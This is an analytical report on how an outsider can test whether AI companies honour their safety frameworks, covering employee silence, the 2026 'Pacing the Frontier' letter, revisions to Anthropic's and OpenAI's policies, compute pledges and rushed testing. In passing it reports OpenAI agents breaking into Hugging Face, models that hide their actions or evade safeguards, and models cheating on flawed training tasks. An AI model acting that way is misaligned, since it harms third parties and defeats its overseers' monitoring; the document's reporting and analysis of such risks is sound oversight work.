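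### Money, channels and rivals at AI companies

AI companies pay many employees partly in equity that vests over several years, and employees who leave or lose their jobs early forfeit the unvested part. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a reported valuation approaching $2 trillion and OpenAI at one above $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). An employee with a large unvested grant had an unusually strong reason to avoid a quarrel with their employer that year.

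Until 2024, OpenAI could also put pressure on people who had already left. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage it. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

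The threat could have worked even if OpenAI never carried it out, because people only had to believe that it might. The next month, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. An assessor should therefore infer little from the silence of people who left OpenAI before the change.

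Most employees who notice a problem try to report it internally first. Three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program had done so. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know, understand or trust the internal reporting channels. One was uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. Another thought using it was more likely to bring subtle, indirect consequences than dismissal.

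AIWI campaigns for better channels, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowers' group may well be more distrustful than their colleagues. Its interviews show the distrust exists, but not how widespread it is. The companies could have helped settle the question, but by July 2025 only OpenAI, of the six AIWI examined, had published its whistleblowing policy, and it did so after criticism of its exit terms.

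Even an employee who trusts a channel for reporting concerns may conclude that using it is pointless. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees who emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said that no extra precautions followed. Colleagues who heard about the exchange may have concluded that sending a similar email would change little.

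In the autumn, OpenAI fired members of its safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that three of them published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, the firings may have made other employees more cautious, since they had to judge the risk without knowing the full facts.

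Many doubters also keep quiet because they sincerely think a less careful rival would take their company's place if it slowed down or lost ground. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, has given fear of "less responsible" competitors as one reason AI companies keep building systems that their own staff consider dangerous. Someone who believes this may privately expect the company to break its promise under pressure and still defend the promise in public, because she thinks criticizing it would mainly help a worse company.

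Employees of several competing companies seem to hold this belief. They could all be right if each is comparing their employer with whoever would replace it, but if they are comparing it with the other companies, the staff of the least careful one must be wrong. The belief is also convenient, especially for anyone with unvested equity, because it lets doubters keep their jobs with a clear conscience. We would therefore expect people to hold it even when the evidence for it is weak.

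### Staff who left, and staff with no opinion

Some employees may stay silent because they lack strong views rather than because they are hiding doubts. In an online discussion of how AI companies might override their employees' preferences, an OpenAI employee said that most people there do not have strong beliefs about where the technology is going, and compared them with Amazon workers, few of whom hold firm views on the future of delivery drones. People care about their pay, their colleagues and their families, and would not try to settle deep disagreements at work even without a taboo against it. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year, which makes it hard to maintain a common outlook.

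Others in the discussion were unconvinced, pointing out that a delivery drone will not kill the people who work on it, whereas AI company leaders have said that their technology might. They also argued that indifference had not always been normal at OpenAI. The employee had acknowledged that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join the company, and that those who do join often leave after becoming stressed or feeling sidelined. If so, the remaining staff are indifferent partly because worried colleagues have left.

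A company can lose its doubters this way without persuading or silencing anybody. Suppose 40 of 100 employees doubt the commitment. In one year, half the doubters leave, and only two of their 20 replacements share their doubts. The number of doubters falls to 22. A survey that employees answered honestly would then show a sharp rise in confidence in the commitment. Recruiters who look for people who will "fit in" can produce the same result without any plan by management.

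How an assessor should interpret a quiet workforce depends on why staff are quiet. If they are hiding doubts, asking in a way that makes it safe to answer should reveal those doubts. If most have no view, they will shrug or invent opinions on the spot, much as Meyer and Rowan's work on schools would suggest. If the doubters have left, the assessor has to find former staff, because current staff can't report what the doubters thought.

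### The July 2026 letter

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,324 signatures by August 2, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

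The signers did not say that they doubted their own companies' safety frameworks, and many did not want to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause". *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes one signer, Dean Ball of OpenAI, as saying that most of those he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's.

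Still, the statement describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down on its own, and in several of those frameworks companies promise to slow down on their own if their safeguards fall short. Someone who agrees with the statement has reason to wonder whether companies facing competition would keep that promise. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote beside her signature that the risks were too consequential to leave to voluntary industry commitments alone.

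Some signers wrote as if this were the kind of cascade that Kuran and Granovetter described, in which people at last voice doubts they have long held. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone sees that the others also want to slow down. Some people still felt a need to hide their names. On the evening of July 28, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous.

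Other signers described a change of mind. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years testing AI capabilities at Google, called the recent pace a shock. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that things were moving much faster than he had expected even a year earlier. Walker Smith of Meta cited the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed only a week before. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists other surprises from the preceding months. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and in June it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code.

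These comments can't settle the matter. Only 70 signers had left one by that evening, and commenting was optional. It is also easier to write that recent events alarmed you than to admit you kept quiet about a danger for years.

The letter may also have drawn so many names because it was unusually safe to sign. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that it asked for preparation rather than action, spoke of "pacing" where earlier campaigns had said "pause", and did not spell out the worst dangers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said the day after publication that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that the letter let everyone at these companies know that executives approved of supporting a slowdown.

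In the threshold model, approval from the top lowers all employees' thresholds at once, but only after they learn of it. Amodei's name was missing when Astral Codex Ten's author first saw the list and appeared later, so early signers at Anthropic may not have known that he would sign. The heads of Google DeepMind and Meta had not signed at that point, and their companies had not endorsed the letter, but some 250 Google and Meta employees signed on the first day.

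Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had also signed an earlier joint letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* describes. That makes it less likely that a general fear of speaking out broke down in July, although people may well have been more afraid to speak about the subject raised in July than about military pressure.

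Better evidence could separate long-hidden doubt from a change of mind, because the two explanations lead us to expect different things.

| What an assessor could examine | If signers had long hidden their doubts | If recent incidents changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| The same people's private messages or anonymous survey answers from the spring | Already as worried as in July | Noticeably less worried |
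| When each person signed | Soon after colleagues' names became visible to them | Soon after an incident, whether or not they could see other names |
| What they had believed about their colleagues | That far fewer agreed with them than really did | No consistent error |
| How many signed anonymously at each company | More where leaders had not endorsed the letter | Little difference between companies |

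The most informative records would be the private ones, which only the companies and the signers have. Anyone can compare anonymity across companies, because the public list gives an employer even for anonymous signers. But people may also withhold their names to avoid online abuse. The organisers would know when each person signed. If they began collecting names before July 21, when OpenAI disclosed the attack, the disclosure can't explain the earliest signatures.

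The list gained 190 names between the evening of July 28, after publication, and August 2, an increase of about a sixth. We might have expected many more if a large number of frightened doubters had only needed to see a thousand colleagues' names. This is weak evidence, because the cascade could have happened earlier, while the organisers were circulating the letter privately.

A mixture seems most likely. Some signers had worked on AI safety for years and were already worried, while others were plainly surprised by what happened in 2026, and the wording was mild enough for both groups. Later support is even harder to interpret. By September, Amodei and Altman were themselves calling for AI development to slow down (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*), so an employee who agreed with them was taking much less of a risk.

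Most employees did not sign the letter. A count that thezvi reproduces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the share who had signed at 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google, including DeepMind. Not signing does not show whether an employee was satisfied with their company's safety commitments or secretly doubted them. Some disagreed with the letter, some probably never saw it, and some may have been waiting for a few more teammates to sign.

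## Turning the written promise into checks and tracking its revisions

An assessor who can't tell why employees are quiet can still read what their employer promised. Safety frameworks are public, so reading one doesn't require anyone inside the company to risk speaking up. It also improves later interviews by letting the assessor ask specific questions. An employee can answer "When did the company decide that this model crossed the threshold?" more usefully than "Does the policy work?"

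### Breaking a sentence into parts

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as the current one. One promise in it covers models that staff use inside the company, including those the public cannot use. Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis of such a model within 30 days of determining that it could pose risks "related to high-stakes misalignment or automated R&D" significantly greater than those of every model it has already analysed publicly. High-stakes misalignment here means a model with access to important systems might sabotage them. Automated R&D means models do the work of researchers, especially AI researchers.

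| Part | In Anthropic's promise | What an assessor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "We" | Who makes the determination |
| Trigger | Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | What counts as significant, and when someone has to decide |
| Required act | Publish an analysis of the model's risks | How much the analysis must contain |
| Deadline | 30 days after the determination | The date of the determination |
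| Record | A dated internal decision and a published analysis | The internal decision, which outsiders can't see |

The trigger is the weakest part because the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, and the company sets no deadline for making one. Suppose staff start using a model on March 1, engineers notice within a week that it is unusually good at hiding what it does, and managers decide on May 20 that its risks are significantly greater than before. If the analysis comes out on June 15, Anthropic has met its deadline with four days to spare, even though the model went into use 106 days earlier.

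An assessor should therefore ask when staff first used the model, when the company made its determination, and when it published. A long delay before the determination breaks no promise, but if the delay grows from one model to the next, somebody may be putting off the decision. Notes on models that Anthropic decided did not qualify would be even more useful, because without them outsiders can't tell whether a company had no qualifying model or never checked.

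### Words that leave nothing to check

An assessor cannot turn some sentences into checks. For example, METR quotes a passage in which xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". No conduct could contradict that wording, because it also allows xAI not to use them.

Amazon's wording is better because it specifies who must act, when, and what they must do. When a model crosses a critical threshold, its development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". But Amazon decides what is appropriate. An assessor can still check whether anyone wrote down the standard for "appropriate" before knowing which safeguards would be ready by launch.

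Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the protections it describes in its periodic risk reports, or to track and report noteworthy departures. Because of the "or", Anthropic keeps its word even if it drops a protection, as long as it reports this in the next edition. An assessor should therefore record the commitment as a promise to report.

Conditions about competitors are harder still to check. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe, it also promises to delay until its protections match theirs. Neither condition holds in a close race that includes one careless company. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often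 lack the information to know which situation it is in. An assessor can still check whether someone at Anthropic regularly studies competitors and writes down which situation seems to apply.

Vague wording isn't proof of bad faith. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will reveal a danger or which controls will contain it, and that fixed lists of controls have proved too rigid. Its own history gives this some support. In October 2024, reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

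Nobody could have noticed that lapse if the policy had called for testing "regularly". A company with precise rules will have small breaches to admit, so an assessor shouldn't treat a record with no breaches as a good sign until she has checked that the rules were precise enough for a breach to be noticed.

A goal that a company calls non-binding can be easier to check than a commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a goal to meet by January 1, 2027. It aimed to find ways around its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and gives October 6, 2026 as the completion date. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, but an outsider can still ask about a specific date, measure and result.

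### Comparing versions

Companies revise their frameworks often and can replace a file without changing its web address, so an assessor should save a dated copy of each version. She should then compare the versions sentence by sentence before reading the company's summary of what it changed.

For each change, she needs to record its direction, whether the company announced it, and how close any model was to triggering the old rule at the time. A change is stricter if the company must now do more, do it sooner or act at a lower level of danger, looser if the reverse is true, and otherwise neutral. Closeness matters because the company has something to gain from relaxing a rule that a model is about to trigger, whereas relaxing one that no model will trigger for years may be routine.

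Anthropic listed five changes in version 3.4, in July 2026.

| Change | Direction | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold for automated AI research does not count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be | Looser, unless Anthropic already read the rule this way | The threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |
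| Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance | Looser | Some material is too sensitive to share widely as the company grows |
| A report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication | Looser | Authors can be more thorough without last-minute updates |
| Anthropic must disclose when it has removed material from the public version | Stricter | The previous report already did this |
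| Several outside reviewers may each read a different part of a report | Neutral or slightly looser | This clarifies the existing rule |

An assessor would learn little from counting the rows, because the changes differ so much in importance. The stricter rule required nothing new of Anthropic, while the change about 200 employees matters most for staff doubt. Anthropic relies on employees who have read the complete report to object if the public version misleads, and it has now reduced their number. A critic may also feel easier to identify among 200 readers than among thousands.

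A single revision can also make a threshold easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. In February, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's policy covered models that could significantly help an expert team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, Anthropic had lowered the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19, but the model now had to be able to stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. An assessor should record these as two changes, then apply both wordings to the test results of existing models to see whether any model crosses only one threshold.

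The promise about internal models has changed too. In Anthropic's February version, chemical or biological risks from an internal model could also trigger the 30-day deadline. The July wording covers only misalignment and automated R&D. This may be reasonable, since the public can't use an internal model to make a weapon, although a thief or a malicious employee could. But in its May changelog entry, Anthropic wrote only that the change "refines our approach" to such updates, so a reader would have to compare the texts to learn whether the promise was narrowed or widened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on changes to the policy, which gives an assessor a second list to check against the texts.

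### Anthropic's pause commitment

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risks acceptable. The policy always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

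In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It kept its existing protections, but security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong protections that it could lower if rivals did not match them, and it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

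The company has a serious case for the change. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The strictest protections might also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that stopping the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

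The thresholds hadn't worked as alarms either. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A company that paused on evidence like this would have had trouble persuading others to do the same, and governments were moving slowly.

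Anthropic also pointed out that it could have kept the old structure and defined its unfinished higher safety levels to be easy to meet. It declined because this would have defeated the policy's purpose. Meyer and Rowan would have expected many organizations to choose the easy definition, so Anthropic's refusal counts in its favour.

On February 10, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 no longer contained that threshold. The timing is less troubling than it looks, because crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had contained the risk of misaligned models, and the company was already publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The most demanding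 requirements applied at higher thresholds. An assessor would need Anthropic's internal forecasts from that winter to learn how soon it expected to reach them.

Anthropic announced the revision prominently but did not make the central change easy to find. The announcement does not contain the word "pause". In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to record the differences from earlier versions in a changelog, but the entry for that version calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. Anthropic's page offers a marked-up comparison for each later revision but not for version 3.0.

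According to thezvi, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments. In April, Anthropic responded to one misreading by adding a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Nobody can hold the company to this statement, because it allows a pause without requiring one. Anthropic has since used this freedom in some form. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November.

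### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company argued that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models improved. It said the new version focused on the most important risks, set stronger requirements for when they count as "sufficiently minimized", and gave clearer guidance on testing, oversight and disclosure. Fortune (2025) reported that several experts praised its clearer risk categories and its attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards.

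OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked under the framework, explaining that the framework was for severe harms of a specific kind and that persuasion did not meet the criteria. It said it would deal with persuasion through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced. He quoted the first version's highest persuasion threshold, which described content able to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" contrary to their interests. OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5, released that February, a medium risk for persuasion, and the first version barred it from releasing anything rated above medium. A persuasion rating one level higher would therefore have blocked a release, although the gap between levels could have been large.

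*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported a new clause under which the company might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective. An assessor can check for the public acknowledgement. If OpenAI lowers a requirement for this reason without publishing a statement, it has broken the promise.

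Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found a change that he said was missing from the company's own list of changes. The framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. This training can bring out abilities that the original model doesn't show, so testing only the original may underestimate the danger. Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was happy overall to see an update that must have taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required.

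OpenAI launched its o3 and o4-mini models the next day and described this as the first launch under version 2. Testing takes weeks, so staff must have prepared at least part of the launch while the old version was in force. An assessor would ask whether anyone had tested fine-tuned versions of o3, and whether the old rule would have required more time than the schedule allowed.

METR was still quoting version 2 in December 2025, and OpenAI applied the framework's Critical threshold to Astra in September 2026. Anyone following OpenAI's revisions now also has to save its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own procedure for approving changes.

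### Telling learning from retreat

Managers may revise a safety commitment because they have learned from experience or because they are tired of expensive rules. The new document can have a reasonable preface either way, so an assessor needs facts that would differ depending on the reason.

She can first check whether the company's reasons account for all of its changes. Anthropic's argument about competitors explains why it would stop promising to pause alone, but not why version 3.0 no longer mentioned cyberattacks, which the earlier policy had listed as a capability under active assessment. Assessing a capability is far less of a burden than pausing. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Two months later, the company revealed the unreleased model that could find long-hidden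 security flaws. Similarly, OpenAI's wish to focus on severe harms explains why it removed persuasion but has no obvious bearing on whether to test fine-tuned models, which could also cause severe harms.

Dated drafts would be better evidence. The company was probably learning if safety staff proposed a change before any model came near the threshold and cited tests that had misled them, but probably retreating if a product manager first proposed it after a disappointing test result. Meeting minutes would also show whether anyone suggested a less burdensome way to preserve the old protection. Williams and Freund list some such measures that Anthropic could have promised without waiting for competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before deploying models above a certain capability.

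An assessor can also apply the old rule to every model released since the revision. If the rule would have delayed any of them, she should look at what the company did instead. If not, the company gained little by dropping it.

Finally, a company that is learning should sometimes discover that its rules are too weak and tighten them in ways that put it at some disadvantage. Anthropic did this in April 2026 by giving the power to demand an outside review of a risk report to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the board. Such a review could embarrass the company, so granting this power is better evidence of good faith than the rule about disclosing removed material.

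On the public evidence, Anthropic learned that it was unwilling to bind itself to pause alone, and it withdrew its promise to do so. Its reasons may be right, but people who had relied on the promise still lost something. The change to OpenAI's testing of fine-tuned models is harder to judge because the company's list of changes gave no reason for it. It could have been a drafting oversight, and OpenAI's testers may have carried on as before. Test records from before and after April 2025 would show whether they did.

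### Scores from outside

Few people have time to do this for every company, but several groups publish scores. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, covered nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, and seven outside experts used that evidence to grade the companies.

Anthropic ranked first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, which one reviewer called a "moving goalpost".

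The index keeps most of its indicators the same from one edition to the next, so it can reveal a retreat across the industry that a reader of one company's framework would miss. The grades are harder to interpret. Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, in the same edition that included a recommendation that the company reverse its retreat on pausing. The experts were grading the whole framework, including its detail and its plans for outside audits, so a reader who saw only the B- would not know that the company had dropped its best-known promise.

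The evidence also comes mostly from what companies choose to reveal. The institute used public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies returned. Its indicators include answering the questionnaire and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A low grade may therefore reflect dangerous conduct, secrecy, or disagreement with the institute's views.

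A study of an earlier set of promises had the same difficulty. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) broke these into specific indicators and scored each company on its publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent.

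The average score for model weight security was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero may reflect poor security, or good security that the company did not disclose, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify, which would make a zero easier to interpret.

The evidence both exercises collect is more useful to an assessor than the overall scores. A company could raise its score by publishing more about what it already does, and a company that quietly stopped following its framework could keep its grade until someone found out.

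## Checking whether the commitment changes budgets, schedules and releases

An assessor can find out sooner by looking at what the company did when following its framework meant losing time or money, for example when a model failed a test a month before its launch.

### The costly-decision test

In a hypothetical group of 100 AI companies, 50 have live safety commitments and 50 have hollow ones. All of them publish a safety framework, so a company that has published one is equally likely to have either kind of commitment. Each company then has a model that fails a safety test shortly before launch. Forty of the companies with live commitments delay the launch. Five of the others also delay, for reasons such as fear of a lawsuit. Of the 45 companies that delay, 40 (89 percent) have live commitments.

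The numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the number of companies with hollow commitments that delay anyway. If the failed test also revealed that the model ignores its users' instructions, most companies would want to fix it before selling it. Perhaps 45 companies with live commitments and 30 with hollow ones would then delay. A delay would raise the probability of a live commitment to only 60 percent. An assessor therefore has to ask what else could have led the company to make each costly decision.

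Companies also choose which decisions to publicise, and they usually announce that they delayed a model for safety but rarely that they launched one over their testers' objections. One delay in two failed tests is stronger evidence that a commitment affects decisions than one delay in twenty. An assessor should therefore ask a company for every case in which the commitment conflicted with its budget, schedule or release plans, including those in which it went ahead anyway.

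### Records to ask for

| Record | What to look up | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | What the company promised for safety work, and what the team received each quarter | Managers refuse the team's requests while it is still below the promised amount |
| Test calendars | Days planned for testing, days the testers had, and when managers set the launch date | Testing gets shorter while the launch date stays put |
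| Authority to stop a release | Who has it, and every occasion on which they tried to use it | Executives overruled them each time |
| Waivers | Who asked for each exception, who approved it and when it expired | The same exception recurs at every launch |
| Failed tests | What staff changed before the next test | They changed the pass mark and left the model alone |

Any of these can have an innocent explanation. For example, people with authority to stop a release may never have used it because no model warranted it. Waivers are probably the most neglected of the five, although an outsider could have learned a good deal from NASA's repeated waivers before the Challenger accident.

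AI companies make similar exceptions, sometimes without calling them waivers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for flaws in the tasks used to train its models. A model that can get a high score by cheating on such a task may learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training longer than they should have been. The company said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings. An assessor would want to know what share of warnings the reviewers dismissed each month, and whether that share rose as a training deadline approached.

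### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for this work. Compute is computing power, which for AI research mostly means time on specialised chips.

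OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people the following May. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to that share. According to a Tech Brew summary, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

That falls short of 20 percent by at least nine-tenths. But one of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never settled how to calculate the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or very little until the fourth.

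Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips by July 2023, so that 1 to 2 percent is 10 to 20 chips.

| Reading of the promise | Chips due in the first year | Share of that amount the team received |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the chips in every year | 200 | 5–10 percent |
| 5 percent of the chips in every year | 50 | 20–40 percent |
| 1–2 percent for three years, and the rest of the same total in the fourth | 10–20 | All of it |

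On the third reading, OpenAI would have to give the work 140 to 170 chips in the final year, and nobody could accuse it of falling behind before then.

OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but The New Yorker's 1 to 2 percent could be a share of whatever the company had later. If OpenAI had tripled its chips to 3,000 by then, 1 to 2 percent would be 30 to 60 chips. That could satisfy the second reading, though it would be less than a third of what the first requires. Old hardware would reduce the computing power those chips provide, since an old chip does less work than a new one.

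OpenAI disputes that the computing power was promised to one team. In the summer of 2024, five U.S. senators asked whether it would honour the pledge. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. The company added that the commitment had always been meant for safety efforts across the company.

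The 2023 announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem and said many teams would contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and it described the team's work as an addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI now counts all its safety research towards the 20 percent, the commitment is easier to meet than the one it announced.

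The senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the pledge, and asked what percentage it was actually spending only if it did not. OpenAI answered that it did, so it did not have to give a number. An assessor should ask for the number whether or not the company says it will honour the pledge.

The refusals Kahn reports are stronger evidence than the percentages. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. So the team lost out to other uses even though it was far below 20 percent. If managers had intended to provide most of the promised computing power in the fourth year, they could have told the team so. Saunders (2024), a former team member, also told a Senate committee that the team had struggled to get the resources it needed.

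Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. They thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it computing power. One source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, a company's public promise has little effect on what a team receives if the team needs an influential leader to obtain what was promised.

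Kahn's sources were anonymous, and several feared losing their jobs or equity. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Publishing its quarterly allocations would settle most of the dispute. By December 2026, 41 of the pledge's 48 months had passed, so that record would be nearly complete.

The pledge also becomes easier to keep as OpenAI grows. If it has ten times as many chips as in 2023, the 200 chips in the example would be only 2 percent of the total. A company that waited until then to allocate those chips could keep the pledge without giving up much, so an assessor should give it less credit.

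### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The Decoder relays reports that the company rushed the model through safety testing in one week. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Senator Chuck Grassley cited the Post's reporting in a letter to OpenAI about agreements that might stop its staff from warning regulators.

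A week may be long enough. Testers can run many automated tests in that time, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need fewer. We would need to know how much time the testers had asked for and which tests they left out.

The party invitation is stronger evidence against OpenAI than the length of the tests, because it suggests that managers chose the launch date before they could know the results, as in the earlier example of performative compliance. It doesn't prove that OpenAI would have ignored a bad result, since companies plan launches in advance and can cancel a party. An assessor would look for a launch that OpenAI postponed because of a test, but in 2024 there was no well-known example.

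### Delays and cancellations in 2026

Of the several cases by the end of 2026, OpenAI's two-week pause in August came closest to something a written rule required. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold, and that OpenAI had never paused any development over safety until then.

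OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to that threshold and to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. It determined on August 7 that its model Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. On August 18 it wrote about the two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause must have begun by about August 4, before the determination. The break-in is therefore the likelier cause, unless early test results had already alarmed managers. The framework may have had more to do with the longer hold on OpenAI's largest training run, which OpenAI restarted on August 28 after introducing new security requirements.

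It is hard to say how much the pause cost OpenAI. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The experts Forlini consulted put the computing costs of investigating the break-in at between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. Delaying Astra may have cost much more. OpenAI continued working on products for customers throughout the pause.

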